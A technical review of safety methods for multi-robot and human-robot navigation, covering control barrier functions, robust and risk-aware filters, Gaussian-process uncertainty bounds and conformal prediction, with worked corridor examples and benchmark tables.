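The weight starts at 1, doubles halfway through training, and doubles again three quarters of the way through. Because the update uses only sampled outcomes, it needs no model of the dynamics. Negative shortfalls count as zero, so a margin in one state cannot offset a violation in another, as it could under a limit on average cost.

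Zhang and colleagues' state-by-state rule keeps task information from safe states, which would be lost if the whole update went to safety whenever any sampled state had a shortfall. They prove that the rule keeps the task gradient from interfering with the safety gradient, but the proof relies on assumptions about the policy network that they cannot guarantee. In practice, the rule improved performance.

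They compared DGPPO with two kinds of baseline on seven simulated tasks, including covering a set of goals, forming a line and moving an object together. The first was InforMARL, a multi-agent learner, trained with penalties of various sizes for safety violations. The second was MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty weight automatically during training. With three agents, the baselines tended to be either safe or good at the task, depending on their settings, and the best settings varied between tasks. DGPPO used the same settings throughout and had the best task performance among the methods with safety rates close to 100%. The pattern held with five and seven agents on the line task, though these are far fewer agents than in the GCBF+ experiments. When the team used the plain margin h as the barrier instead of the learned V, the safety rate on one transport task fell by about 15%.

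Changing κ had the effect the theory predicts. Setting κ to 1, which does not allow V to decrease, made the agents overcautious. Setting it to −0.2, which allows V to become negative in a single step, led to an unsafe policy. Varying κ between 0 and 1 made little difference.

### HMARL-CBF: learned choices above written barriers

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) keeps hand-written barriers and uses learning to coordinate the agents. A high-level policy chooses a *skill* for each vehicle: cruise, speed up, yield, or change lane to the left or right. A skill lasts until the vehicle completes it or a time limit expires, so vehicles get new skills at different times. Within a skill, a quadratic program picks the steering and acceleration. Its barriers keep the vehicle on the road and at a speed-dependent distance from other vehicles. A second network sets the program's parameters,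 including how fast each margin may shrink and how large the protected region is.

The tests used five busy road layouts in the MetaDrive driving simulator. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The table also shows CoPo, the best baseline in three of the five layouts, and a version of HMARL-CBF that chose skills at random.

| Layout (vehicles in training) | HMARL-CBF | CoPo | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Random skills | HMARL-CBF in denser traffic |
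|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging (15) | 99% | 48% | 34% | 94% | 98% with 20 |
| Intersection (30) | 97% | 73% | 8% | 86% | 94% with 40 |
| Roundabout (30) | 99% | 80% | 2% | 68% | 98% with 40 |
| Bottleneck (25) | 99% | 75% | 6% | 65% | 98% with 30 |
| Tollgate (40) | 99% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 99% with 45 |

Much of the success comes from the barriers and their tuned parameters, since even random skills beat CoPo in three layouts. When Ahmad and colleagues fixed the low-level parameters at the ends of their allowed ranges instead of tuning them, success fell to 52% in merging and to zero in every other layout.

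### Moving along a constraint manifold

Solving a quadratic program for every agent at every step slows training. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace the quadratic program with a formula. They rewrite the requirement h(x) ≥ 0 as the equation h(x) − μ = 0, where μ is an added variable that must stay positive. The combinations of x and μ that satisfy the equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and an agent that moves only along this surface stays safe.

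The controller changes μ at the rate α(μ)·u_μ, where u_μ is an artificial action. On the surface h equals μ, so ḣ = α(h)·u_μ. If u_μ never goes below −1, then ḣ ≥ −α(h), which is the barrier condition. The formula for the real action has three parts. The first cancels any motion that would carry the agent off the surface, including motion caused by its neighbours. The second corrects numerical drift, and the third keeps the part of the nominal action that runs along the surface. On the same hardware, training took about 9 hours, compared with an estimated 137 hours with quadratic programs.

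A graph network above this fixed controller gives each agent a nearby target position every eight steps. In a task where three agents had to cover three goals, a plain goal-seeking controller kept 32% of agents safe. Adding the manifold raised this to 97.6%, but only 49% of agents both stayed safe and reached a goal. Adding learned targets as well raised these figures to 99.8% and 87%.

Guo and colleagues' method kept between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents safe across six tasks, including two with simulated drones, and outperformed DGPPO, InforMARL and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Unlike the learned baselines, it was also safe from the start of training. Guo and colleagues then tested policies trained with three agents on a map of the same size with up to 21 agents or obstacles. Their method's safety rate stayed near 100%, while the baselines' rates dropped sharply.

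### What the theorems cover

All four methods come with a safety theorem, and each theorem depends on a condition that the tested system may not meet.

| Method | The theorem requires | In the tested system |
|---|---|---|
| GCBF+ | A network that meets the barrier conditions in every state | Training penalises violations at sampled states |
| DGPPO | The exact constraint value, computed from what each agent can sense | A network estimates it from sampled runs |
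| HMARL-CBF | Barrier constraints that hold at every instant, under the assumed vehicle model | The model is a simplification of the simulated vehicles |
| Constraint manifold | Continuous time, exact observations and an available action that meets all active constraints | The controller acts in steps and considers only the three nearest neighbours or obstacles |

For GCBF+ and DGPPO, the theorem applies to an ideal barrier, and the trained network is an unverified approximation of it. Even a loss of zero on the sampled states does not guarantee that the network meets the barrier conditions at the states between them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the DGPPO paper that it is hard to satisfy the constraints at all states with learning. The evidence that these networks are safe is therefore their measured safety rate.

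The other two methods have explicit barriers, so their theorems apply to the formulas the agents use. They fail when the theorems' assumptions do not hold. Guo and colleagues trace their remaining violations to time steps, ignored neighbours, imperfect observations and crowding. An agent in the plane has two control inputs, so the proof allows at most two active constraints, and a third neighbour can exceed that limit. In HMARL-CBF the network can also change the size of the protected region, and the theorem applies only to the resulting region.

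The safety rates reported for DGPPO and the constraint-manifold method are the share of *agents* that stay safe for a whole run. The share of runs in which every agent stays safe can be lower. With three agents and a rate of 98.6%, up to 4.2% of runs could contain a violation. At 99.8% in a team of 1,000, two agents per run would be unsafe on average. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports no violations on standard benchmarks, but a finite test can't rule out a small failure rate.

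### A stranger among copies

In GCBF+ and DGPPO, every agent in training runs the same policy, and the learned barrier depends on all of them doing so. GCBF+ labels a state safe if no agents collide when all of them follow the learned policy. The constraint value in DGPPO is the smallest future margin under the same assumption. Either barrier can therefore be positive at a state that is safe only because the other agent will give way.

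The half split in the corridor failed in the same way when the other actor ignored its share. The assumption that the other actor will do its share is harder to spot in a learned barrier because it isn't written in a formula. If the partner always slowed down in training, the robot's network was never trained to output a negative value when a stranger doesn't slow down.

A second difficulty is that GCBF+ classes its inputs as agents, goals or lidar points, and none of these fits a person who walks towards the robot without regard for it. If the robot treats the person as an agent, it relies on them to cooperate. If the person appears only as lidar points, the velocity entries for those points are set to zero, as if the person were standing still.

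Hand-written barriers can contain the same assumption. In the constraint-manifold method, the safety margin between two agents includes a braking distance that assumes both brake. If each can brake at 2 metres per second squared and they close at 4 metres per second, this distance is 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 metres. If a stranger contributes 2 metres per second of that closing speed and does not slow down, the robot has to remove the whole closing speed alone, by braking and then backing away, and needs 4 metres. The proof also requires the robot to cancel the effect of its neighbours' motion exactly. That effect includes their current acceleration, because the margin depends on closing speed, but the stated assumption is only that the robot observes positions and velocities.

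Tests with more agents do not show how a learned policy copes with agents that behave differently, since they only add copies of the same policy. Moving obstacles are a closer substitute for an unfamiliar agent. In MIT's demonstrations, six drones swapped places around a moving obstacle. Wang, Shu and colleagues trained only with static obstacles, then flew eight drones past a large obstacle that moved at random and whose velocity the drones did not know. All eight reached their goals without a collision. This is encouraging, but the demonstration gives no failure rate, and the obstacle did not respond to the drones as a person would.

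## Bounding other actors' motion with worst cases and Gaussian processes

A robot that cannot count on a pedestrian to cooperate needs a limit on how the pedestrian might move. In the corridor example, the barrier condition is u ≤ g − 1 − w, where w is the pedestrian's approach speed. So far the filter has used the latest measurement of w, but the condition has to hold until the next update, and the pedestrian may speed up before then.

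A *robust control barrier function* replaces the single value of w with an *uncertainty set* W of possible values. The action must satisfy the barrier condition for every one of them. In the notation of Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, adapted to the corridor, the requirement at every safe state is

max over u of ( min over w in W of ḣ(x, u, w) ) ≥ −α(h(x)).

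The inner minimum corresponds to the worst motion for a given action. The outer maximum means that at least one available action must satisfy the condition even under that motion. An action that satisfies the condition for the worst w in W satisfies it for every w in W, so the earlier proof of forward invariance still holds as long as the true w lies in W.

As before, a robot that allows for approach speeds of up to 2 metres per second may drive at 1 metre per second when the gap is 4 metres. Suppose instead that an engineer fits a Gaussian distribution to recorded pedestrian speeds, with a mean of 1 metre per second and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the robot allows only for speeds up to 1.59, the upper end of the middle 95% of this distribution, it may drive at 1.41 metres per second at the same gap. About one pedestrian in 40 will walk faster than 1.59. If one of them keeps approaching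 at 2 metres per second, the barrier condition is violated by 0.41 metres per second, and the robot can end up 0.59 metres away instead of 1 metre, even if it can reverse.

### The cost of planning for the worst

For some sets of possible disturbances, the worst case has a short formula. Jankovic and Santillo treat another agent's unknown acceleration as a disturbance of size at most w̄, and subtract w̄ times the barrier condition's sensitivity to that disturbance from the condition. This term does not depend on the robot's action, so the filter remains a quadratic program. However, the program is not guaranteed to have a solution when one agent has to avoid all the others by itself.

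In crowds it often has none. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot among five moving obstacles that avoided each other but ignored the robot. Small random errors affected the obstacles' predicted positions. Two of the filters used a cone barrier, which keeps the robot's relative velocity from pointing at an obstacle. These are the results over 120 layouts:

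| Filter | Program always had a solution | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone barrier, errors ignored | 75.0% | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| Cone barrier, worst-case errors | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Adaptive risk level | 100% | 91.7% | 5.8% |

The worst-case filter had no collisions, but in almost three quarters of the runs it became infeasible, meaning that it had no permitted action left. In both cone rows, arrivals and collisions add up to exactly the number of runs that stayed feasible, so the collision count of zero covers only those runs. A real robot might have collided in the others.

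The filter in the last row uses *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst fraction β of cases. For the Gaussian pedestrian and β = 0.05, that is the average speed of the fastest 5%, which is 1.62 metres per second, so the robot may drive at 1.38 metres per second. Wang and colleagues start with β close to zero and raise it, up to a ceiling, until the program has a solution. This keeps the robot moving, but it also makes the robot accept the most risk where it has the least room. The filter also uses a safety radius that grows when the robot and an obstacle approach each other, which makes the robot turn away earlier. Without this radius, collisions rose to 13.3%.

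### Learning the set from observed motion

The alternative to loosening a worst-case bound is to estimate a tighter one from data. Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, did this for a robot among agents whose behaviour it does not know in advance. For each other agent they use the barrier

h = √(a(‖Δp‖ − D)) − c,

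where ‖Δp‖ is the distance between the two, D is the required distance, c is the closing speed and a is an acceleration that the robot can always produce relative to the other agent. This looks like the pairwise barrier for robots with different braking abilities, but it does not rely on the other agent braking, so the robot bears the whole duty to avoid a collision. It is also more cautious, because it assumes that the gap keeps shrinking at the full closing speed while the robot brakes. With a = 2 metres per second squared, a distance of 4 metres and D = 1, it allows a closing speed of 2.45 metres per second. An exact stopping distance would allow 3.46.

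This barrier still contains a worst-case limit. The designer calculates *a* by taking the robot's own acceleration limit and subtracting the most that the relative velocity could change if the robot did nothing. That requires some limit on how sharply the other agents turn, brake or speed up.

To model the other agents' motion, the robot starts with a simple prediction of each agent's next position and velocity. The *residual* d is the actual position and velocity minus the predicted ones. If the robot predicts that a pedestrian will walk at 1 metre per second and they walk at 1.2, that component of the residual is 0.2. A Gaussian process uses an agent's last few residuals to estimate the next one, giving a mean μ and a covariance Σ. The components of a residual can vary together, as when a pedestrian who veers left also slows down, so Cheng and colleagues use a *matrix-variate* Gaussian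 process, which includes a matrix Ω of covariances between the components.

The parameters of this model need fitting before the robot sets out. In a Gaussian process, the predicted covariance depends on the states in which the robot made its observations, but not on the values it observed. The width of the bound therefore comes mostly from Ω and from two parameters that set the size of the residuals and how quickly they change between states. Cheng and colleagues fit these parameters by maximising the likelihood of a set of recorded interactions, using gradient descent from several starting points. If the robot then meets a pedestrian who is more erratic than the recorded ones, new observations shift the centre of the bound but do not widen it.

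The mean and covariance define a *confidence ellipsoid*,

(d − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (d − μ) ≤ k,

which contains the next residual with probability 1 − δ if the residuals are Gaussian. The chi-squared distribution gives the value of k, about 9.5 for δ = 0.05 and a residual with four components. A curved set would make the filter's optimisation slower, so the method encloses the ellipsoid in a box aligned with its axes. Along an axis with variance λ, the box extends √(kλ) to either side of the mean. The corners add some caution. In four dimensions, the box around a 95% ellipsoid holds about 99% of a Gaussian distribution.

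### Turning the min-max problem into a quadratic program

The box is a *polytope*, a region with flat faces, so a list of linear inequalities Gd ≤ b describes it. The remaining problem is to find the action closest to the nominal one that satisfies the barrier condition for every d in the box. In discrete time, d appears inside a distance and a square root. Cheng and colleagues replace the left side of the condition with a simpler expression that is never larger, and require

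k_c − H₁d − uᵀH₂d − H₃u ≥ 0 for every d with Gd ≤ b,

where k_c, H₁, H₂ and H₃ depend only on the present state and the bounds. The difficulty is the product of u and d, which makes the worst residual depend on the action. If the robot swerves left, the worst pedestrian is one who steps the same way, and if it swerves right, the worst pedestrian steps right.

One solution is to write a separate constraint for each corner of the set, since a linear expression always reaches its worst value at a corner. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (2021) uses this fact for disturbance sets spanned by a fixed list of functions, and aims at filters that run more than 100 times per second. But a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners and only 2n faces, so a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners and 20 faces.

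Cheng and colleagues work with the faces, using the *dual* of a linear program. Give each face a multiplier that is zero or positive, and collect the multipliers in a row ξ such that

ξG = H₁ + uᵀH₂.

Multiplying the inequalities Gd ≤ b by ξ then gives (H₁ + uᵀH₂)d ≤ ξb for every d in the box. The single number ξb therefore covers all possible residuals at once, and the requirement becomes

H₃u + ξb ≤ k_c.

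The constraints no longer contain the unknown d and are linear in u and ξ, so a quadratic program can choose both together. This step does not make the limit on u any more conservative, because the smallest possible ξb equals the true worst case. In the corridor, the box has two faces, w ≤ 1.59 and −w ≤ −0.41. The solver assigns a multiplier of 1 to the first and 0 to the second, which gives u + 1.59 ≤ 3, or u ≤ 1.41, as before.

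Cohen and colleagues later used the same dual for continuous-time systems in which the effect of the robot's actuators is also uncertain. They also shrink the box during operation by discarding values inconsistent with the data. That works for a fixed quantity such as friction, but not for a pedestrian's speed, because someone who has walked slowly for ten seconds can still start running.

### The test among agents who ignore the robot

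Cheng and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with 3 to 12 other agents that each headed for a random goal. About half of these agents ignored everyone else, and the rest used their own barriers with random settings. The robot did not know which agents were which. Both the robust filter (with δ = 0.05) and the ordinary multi-agent barrier ran on the same 1,000 random set-ups.

The robot collided in 1.5% of runs with the robust filter and in 15.0% with the ordinary one. In runs without a collision, its average margin was 7.4 with the robust filter and 7.3 with the ordinary one, so the improvement did not come from keeping much further away from other agents. The comparison does not include how long the robot took to reach its goal. The recordings used to fit the Gaussian process came from the same simulator as the test, so the other agents behaved like those in the data.

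Newer systems often get the uncertainty from a neural network that forecasts a person's path. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a robot works beside a human operator, and the barrier tightens as the forecast of the operator's hand motion becomes less certain. The method caps the forecast variance to prevent overcaution when the network overestimates it, but the cap also limits the extra margin when the high variance is accurate.

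### A bound for one step

Cheng and colleagues state their main theorem as collision avoidance with probability at least 1 − δ, but the proof shows only that, with probability 1 − δ, the next residual lies in the box and the chosen action therefore satisfies the barrier condition for that step. This is a per-step guarantee, and forward invariance needs the condition to hold at every step. With δ = 0.05 and 80 steps, the chance that every residual lies in its box could be as low as 0.95⁸⁰, or 1.7%, even if the steps are independent. Each box also covers only one other agent. With 12 other agents, the chance that at least one residual falls outside its box could be as high as 60% in a single step.

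The measured collision rate was far lower than these figures allow, for reasons that are not part of the theorem. The box holds more than 95% of a Gaussian distribution, and a residual outside it may point away from the robot. Breaking the barrier condition once also usually reduces the margin without eliminating it, and the filter can restore the margin at the next step. The 98.5% collision-free rate is therefore evidence about the simulated crowd and does not confirm a 95% guarantee, which concerns a different quantity.

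The theorem also requires the quadratic program to have a solution. The paper shows that the barrier is valid for one other agent if the robot can accelerate in any direction relative to it, which a car at rest cannot do. With several agents, the constraints can still conflict. The theorem further requires the robot to observe every agent's current state perfectly. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) instead allows for errors in measurement as well as in motion.

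The third condition is that the residuals are Gaussian, which Cheng and colleagues call a strong assumption. Luo and colleagues' method requires only that the errors are bounded, whatever their distribution. Methods such as the one in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) avoid assuming a distribution by adjusting the barrier's margin based on observed errors.

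### A pedestrian with two possible intentions

People often choose between distinct options, which a Gaussian describes badly. Suppose the pedestrian is equally likely to stop or walk at 2 metres per second. The mean and standard deviation are both 1 metre per second, so the upper end of the 95% range is 1 + 1.96 = 2.96 metres per second. The robot may then drive at only 0.04 metres per second, although the pedestrian never exceeds 2 and a robot speed of 1 would always satisfy the barrier condition. The Gaussian also makes 1 metre per second the most likely walking speed, although the pedestrian never walks at that speed.

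The same mistake can make the bound too small when the chances are unequal. If 4 pedestrians in 100 walk at 2 metres per second and the others stand still, the mean speed is 0.08 metres per second and the standard deviation is 0.39. The bound that only 1 pedestrian in 1,000 should exceed is 1.29 metres per second, but 4% of pedestrians exceed it, 40 times as many as should.

Cheng and colleagues left behaviour with several modes to future work. The obvious remedy is a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted combination of Gaussians with one for each intention. In the corridor, the filter would require u ≤ 3 in case the pedestrian stops and u ≤ 1 in case they walk, so the robot could drive at 1 metre per second.

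*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines such a mixture with reinforcement learning. Its policy proposes an action and chooses a risk level and an extra margin for each nearby obstacle. A differentiable quadratic program then enforces one CVaR condition for each intention. In a simulated crowd of 20 obstacles, which mostly moved ahead but sometimes veered left or right, the robot collided in 2.6% of runs. It collided in 43.0% of runs with an ordinary barrier filter and in 16.2% with BarrierNet, which also learns through a barrier layer but ignores the uncertainty. With 30 obstacles, more than in training, DiffCVaR's collision rate rose to 7.8%.

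These results depended on the simulator giving the filter the mixture from which it drew the obstacles' motion, which a real robot would have to estimate. The filter also considered only the three nearest obstacles, and it used slack when its program had no solution, in which case the guarantee no longer held. Wang and colleagues prove that the chance of staying safe for K steps is at least (1 − β)ᴷ, where β is the total risk per step, but they set β to 0.5. After 20 steps, or two seconds, this bound is about one in a million, and even the tighter version in their proof is only about 1%, so neither explains the low collision rate in the experiments.

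The implementation gives every intention of an obstacle the same risk level, so the constraints don't depend on the mixture's weights, and a rare swerve restricts the robot as much as a common one. This is cautious, but adding more possible intentions can make the constraints infeasible again, as with the worst-case filter.

The further ahead a forecast reaches, the more likely its distribution is to have several peaks. Kaypak and colleagues point out that their networks predict a Gaussian for each step, but the distribution after several steps need not be Gaussian or have a single peak. They therefore simulate many random trajectories and do not fit one Gaussian to the result. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) tested forecasts from *diffusion models*, networks that generate possible paths from random noise, with a planner in a Y-shaped corridor. Given a single forecast,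 the planner committed to one future. Several forecasts covered more futures but lacked a reliable measure of uncertainty at each step, and drawing enough samples to estimate that uncertainty slowed the controller down. The paper's own method calibrates the uncertainty, and omitting this step consistently lowered the success rate in dense crowds.

### Rare behaviour

A mixture can represent the intentions that appear in the data, but collisions may come from behaviour that rarely appears there. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) calculates what level of risk would be acceptable. A car with a 0.1% risk of a safety violation in every ten seconds would have one about every three hours. Human drivers' risk over the same interval is below one in ten million. The paper sets a target of one in 100 million, but the planning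 methods it surveys all had target risks of one in 1,000 or more.

Cheng's Caltech thesis, *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (2021), tests whether common models of human behaviour could support such a target. It uses the paths of cars filmed by drones on German motorways. For each test path, Cheng fitted a model to recorded paths from nearly identical situations, then checked whether the car stayed within the predicted bound over a two-second horizon. The test favoured the models because it included no unfamiliar situations and the lane each driver was heading for was given.

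The Gaussian model was reasonably accurate for bounds that should fail at least 1% of the time. For bounds that should fail less often, it was highly inaccurate, and mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better. A bound of five standard deviations around a car was also impractical. Because drivers occasionally swerve, it reached into the neighbouring lanes, and another car could hardly drive alongside without entering it.

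More training data does not fix a model that assumes the wrong distribution. Cheng generated artificial data by adding uneven noise to a Gaussian and fitted a new Gaussian to 10,000 points. At low risk levels, violations were more than ten times as frequent as the fitted model predicted, and adding training data did not help. With evenly spread noise, the model was far too cautious. An engineer who knows only that the data are not Gaussian therefore cannot tell whether the bound is too wide or too narrow.

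Models that assume no particular shape for the distribution need data that include the rare events. Cheng also tried *quantile regression*, which directly estimates a region containing the desired share of paths. The amount of data it needed grew in inverse proportion to the risk level. At a risk level of one in 100 million, that trend implies trillions of kilometres of driving, comparable to the 5 trillion that all vehicles in the United States covered in 2018. A general lower bound from learning theory on the data required grows at least as fast, so a better method that also assumes no shape is unlikely to avoid the problem.

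Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining independent parts. If a laser scanner and a camera each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, and their errors are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. This does not carry over easily to forecasts of people, because two forecasting models trained on similar data are likely to miss the same swerve.

Cheng proposes relying partly on rules rather than treating human behaviour as purely random. Under a *behavioural contract*, road users signal what they intend and accept the resulting obligations. For example, a driver who has signalled that they will yield may not then speed up into the merging car. The robot can exclude such actions from its uncertainty set without estimating how rare they are. This set is smaller than a purely worst-case one, but the guarantee no longer covers a driver who breaks the contract.

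## Setting safety margins from recorded prediction errors

*Conformal prediction* turns recorded prediction errors into a bound without assuming they follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. It uses only the errors' order, from smallest to largest. In the simplest version, *split* conformal prediction, engineers train a forecasting model on one part of their data and record its errors on the rest, called the calibration set.

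Suppose the engineers recorded 19 pedestrians in the corridor, and each error is the amount by which a pedestrian's approach speed exceeded the forecast. They use the 18th smallest error as a 90% bound on the next one. If that error is 0.7 metres per second and the forecast for the next pedestrian is 1 metre per second, the bound on the approach speed w is 1.7 metres per second. At a gap g of 4 metres, the barrier condition u ≤ g − 1 − w then limits the robot's speed u to 1.3 metres per second.

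If nothing distinguishes the next pedestrian from the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked. In 18 of those places, or 90%, it does not exceed the 18th smallest recorded error. With n records and an allowed miss rate α (no longer the function in the barrier condition), the bound is the kth smallest recorded error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

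The rule needs more records when α is smaller. A 99% bound takes at least 99 records, because with fewer, the required position lies beyond the largest recorded error and the bound is infinite. Meeting the target risk of one in 100 million that Cheng, Murray and Burdick set would take almost 100 million records. Conformal prediction therefore needs data on rare events, as quantile regression does.

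The 90% is also an average over both the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected and the situations that pedestrians are in. If the pedestrians are independent, about one in twelve calibration sets of 19 gives a bound that covers fewer than 80% of later pedestrians. If the bound covers 97.5% of the people who walk straight on and 60% of those who turn, and one person in five turns, the overall coverage is still 90%.

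### Why interaction data break the rule

The counting argument requires the records and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution always meet this condition (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023, *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*).

Prediction errors recorded during an encounter between a robot and a person are usually not exchangeable, meaning that their order matters. A pedestrian who walks faster than forecast at one step will probably do so at the next, so 19 consecutive errors from one person are weak evidence about anyone else. Each state also depends on the previous state and on what the robot did there. Crowds change during the day, and changing the robot's policy alters the behaviour it has to predict.

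One remedy is to treat a whole run as a single record and use its largest error as the score. Runs with different people can be exchangeable even though the steps within each run are not. The resulting bound covers every step of the next run at once, so there is no need to add up the risks of the separate steps. It is wider than a bound for a single step because it has to exceed the largest error in most runs.

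Another remedy is to give more weight to the records most like the new case, usually the latest ones. Farinhas and colleagues extend the guarantee to weighted records, but the extended guarantee has an extra term that depends on how far the data are from exchangeable. Other methods correct the bound while the robot is operating.

### Single cases and long-run averages

*Conformal risk control* limits the average size of a loss instead of the chance of a miss. The loss L(λ) can be any bounded quantity that never rises as the margin λ grows. Engineers choose the smallest λ for which

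(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + L_max) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where L_max is the largest possible loss. In effect, the formula gives the new case the worst possible loss. Its expected loss is then at most α, if the cases are exchangeable. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which a miss costs 1 and a hit costs 0. With 19 records and α = 0.1, the formula allows one miss, since (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, so the margin is again the 18th smallest error. As *NL2RCtrl* (2026) notes, the most cautious setting must also keep the loss at or below α in every case, or the target may be out of reach.

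*Adaptive conformal inference* makes no assumption about how the data arise. It replaces the fixed α with a working value α(k) and updates it after every step:

α(k+1) = α(k) + η(α − e(k)),

where e(k) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each miss lowers the working value by 0.045, which widens the bound, and each hit raises it by 0.005. The two balance when one prediction in ten misses. If the working value falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite and the next error cannot exceed it, so misses cannot keep piling up.

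This guarantee applies to the long-run miss rate. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) gives a limit on how far the miss rate can be from α after T steps. With the numbers above and a working value that starts at 0.1, the limit is 19/T. A crossing of 80 steps could therefore have up to 34% misses, and the limit falls to one percentage point only after 1,900 steps. The misses can also cluster, so a robot could meet the target overall while being overcautious in an empty corridor and wrong too often in a crowd.

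*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of update to the robot's decision rule, without constructing a bound on the prediction. A parameter sets how cautious the robot is, and each loss above a target ε makes it more cautious. The paper proves that the average loss exceeds ε by at most a constant divided by the number of steps, whatever the people do. The proof assumes that some setting is cautious enough to bring the average loss down within a fixed number of steps.

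The test among recorded pedestrians aimed to keep the robot's average distance from people at 2 metres or more. A robot could meet that target and still collide with people, for example by spending half its time 4 metres away and the other half in contact with someone. The robot avoided collisions when η was large enough, but it collided when η was close to zero because it adapted too slowly.

| Variant | What it limits | What it requires |
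|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Chance of a miss in one new case | Exchangeable records |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss in one new case | Exchangeable records, or an allowance for the shift |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Share of misses over a long run | A bound that may become infinite |
| Conformal decision theory | Average loss over a long run | A setting cautious enough to lower the loss in time |

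### A margin on the barrier value

Gonzales, Mizuta, Leung and Ratliff combine conformal risk control with a barrier filter in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (IROS, October 2025; posted online March 2026). They wanted a guarantee for each time step, which a limit on the long-run average does not give.

They measure errors in the barrier condition instead of errors in the pedestrian's path. With a rate constant of 1, the *barrier value* is

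b = ḣ + h − m,

where m is a margin that keeps the condition valid until the next update. An action meets the condition if b ≥ 0. The robot cannot calculate b in advance because it depends on what the person does, so it calculates a prediction b̂ from the forecast.

Suppose the gap in the corridor is 4 metres, the robot drives at 1.3 metres per second, and it predicts that the pedestrian will approach at 1 metre per second. Without m, b̂ is 3 − 2.3 = 0.7. If the pedestrian actually approaches at 1.5 metres per second, b is 0.2 and the error is 0.5. A pedestrian who drifts sideways can end up just as far from the forecast position, which would widen a bound on the path, but the barrier value hardly changes because the gap closes at nearly the same speed.

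The filter then requires b̂ − λ ≥ 0, so a larger λ is stricter. The loss is the amount by which the error exceeds the margin:

L(λ) = max(0, |b − b̂| − λ).

With λ = 0.7, an error of 0.5 costs nothing and an error of 0.9 costs 0.2. Because the data come from encounters, Gonzales and colleagues use the weighted version of risk control. Record i has the weight wᵢ = ρⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ, with ρ between 0 and 1, so older records count less. They take the smallest λ for which

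(w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + L_max) / (W + 1) ≤ α,

where W is the sum of the weights.

The weighting limits how much a large data set can help. Farinhas and colleagues used ρ = 0.99 in one experiment. With that value, W never exceeds 99 however many records there are, so the L_max term adds at least L_max/100 to the left side. If α is 0.01 and L_max is greater than 1, no margin qualifies.

The result is E[L(λ)] ≤ α + β. The shift term β is the range of the loss multiplied by a weighted sum of distances. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution changes when one record is swapped with the new case. If the data are exchangeable, β is zero. Otherwise, Farinhas and colleagues say its true value is typically unknown. Gonzales and colleagues argue only that it is likely to be small when behaviour drifts gradually.

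### From an expected loss to a probability

A small expected loss does not by itself mean that violations are rare. Gonzales and colleagues get a probability from *Markov's inequality*, which states that a non-negative quantity exceeds ε with a chance of at most its average divided by ε. They set

ε = (α + β)/γ,

so the error exceeds λ + ε with a chance of at most γ. If the filter requires b̂ − (λ + ε) ≥ 0, the true barrier condition holds with a chance of at least 1 − γ. A robot that is safe now then stays safe until the next update with at least that chance.

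A single safety margin λ would have to suit both a quiet corridor and a confusing encounter, so the researchers train a network to choose it. They simulate many encounters in which the robot uses an ordinary barrier filter, process them in batches, and calculate a margin for each time step from all the records from that step to the end of the run. They then train a small recurrent network, an LSTM with two layers of 32 units, to predict these margins. Its inputs are the states of the robot and the person, the distance between them, the predicted barrier value and the time step. While the robot drives, the network supplies a new λ at every step.

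### The tests in a simulated crowd

For the main test, Gonzales and colleagues simulated a crowd using a diffusion model trained on recordings of real pedestrians. They ran each of five layouts 100 times, and also ran 100 head-on encounters with one simulated person, who passed on a random side and moved with added noise. MPPI is a planner that samples many possible action sequences and has no safety guarantee.

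| Method | Collided | Broke the safety constraint | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd: ordinary barrier filter | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd: fixed λ | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd: λ from the network | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| Crowd: MPPI | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |
| One person: ordinary barrier filter | 16.0% | 57.0% | 100% |
| One person: fixed λ | 0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| One person: λ from the network | 2.0% | 15.0% | 78.0% |

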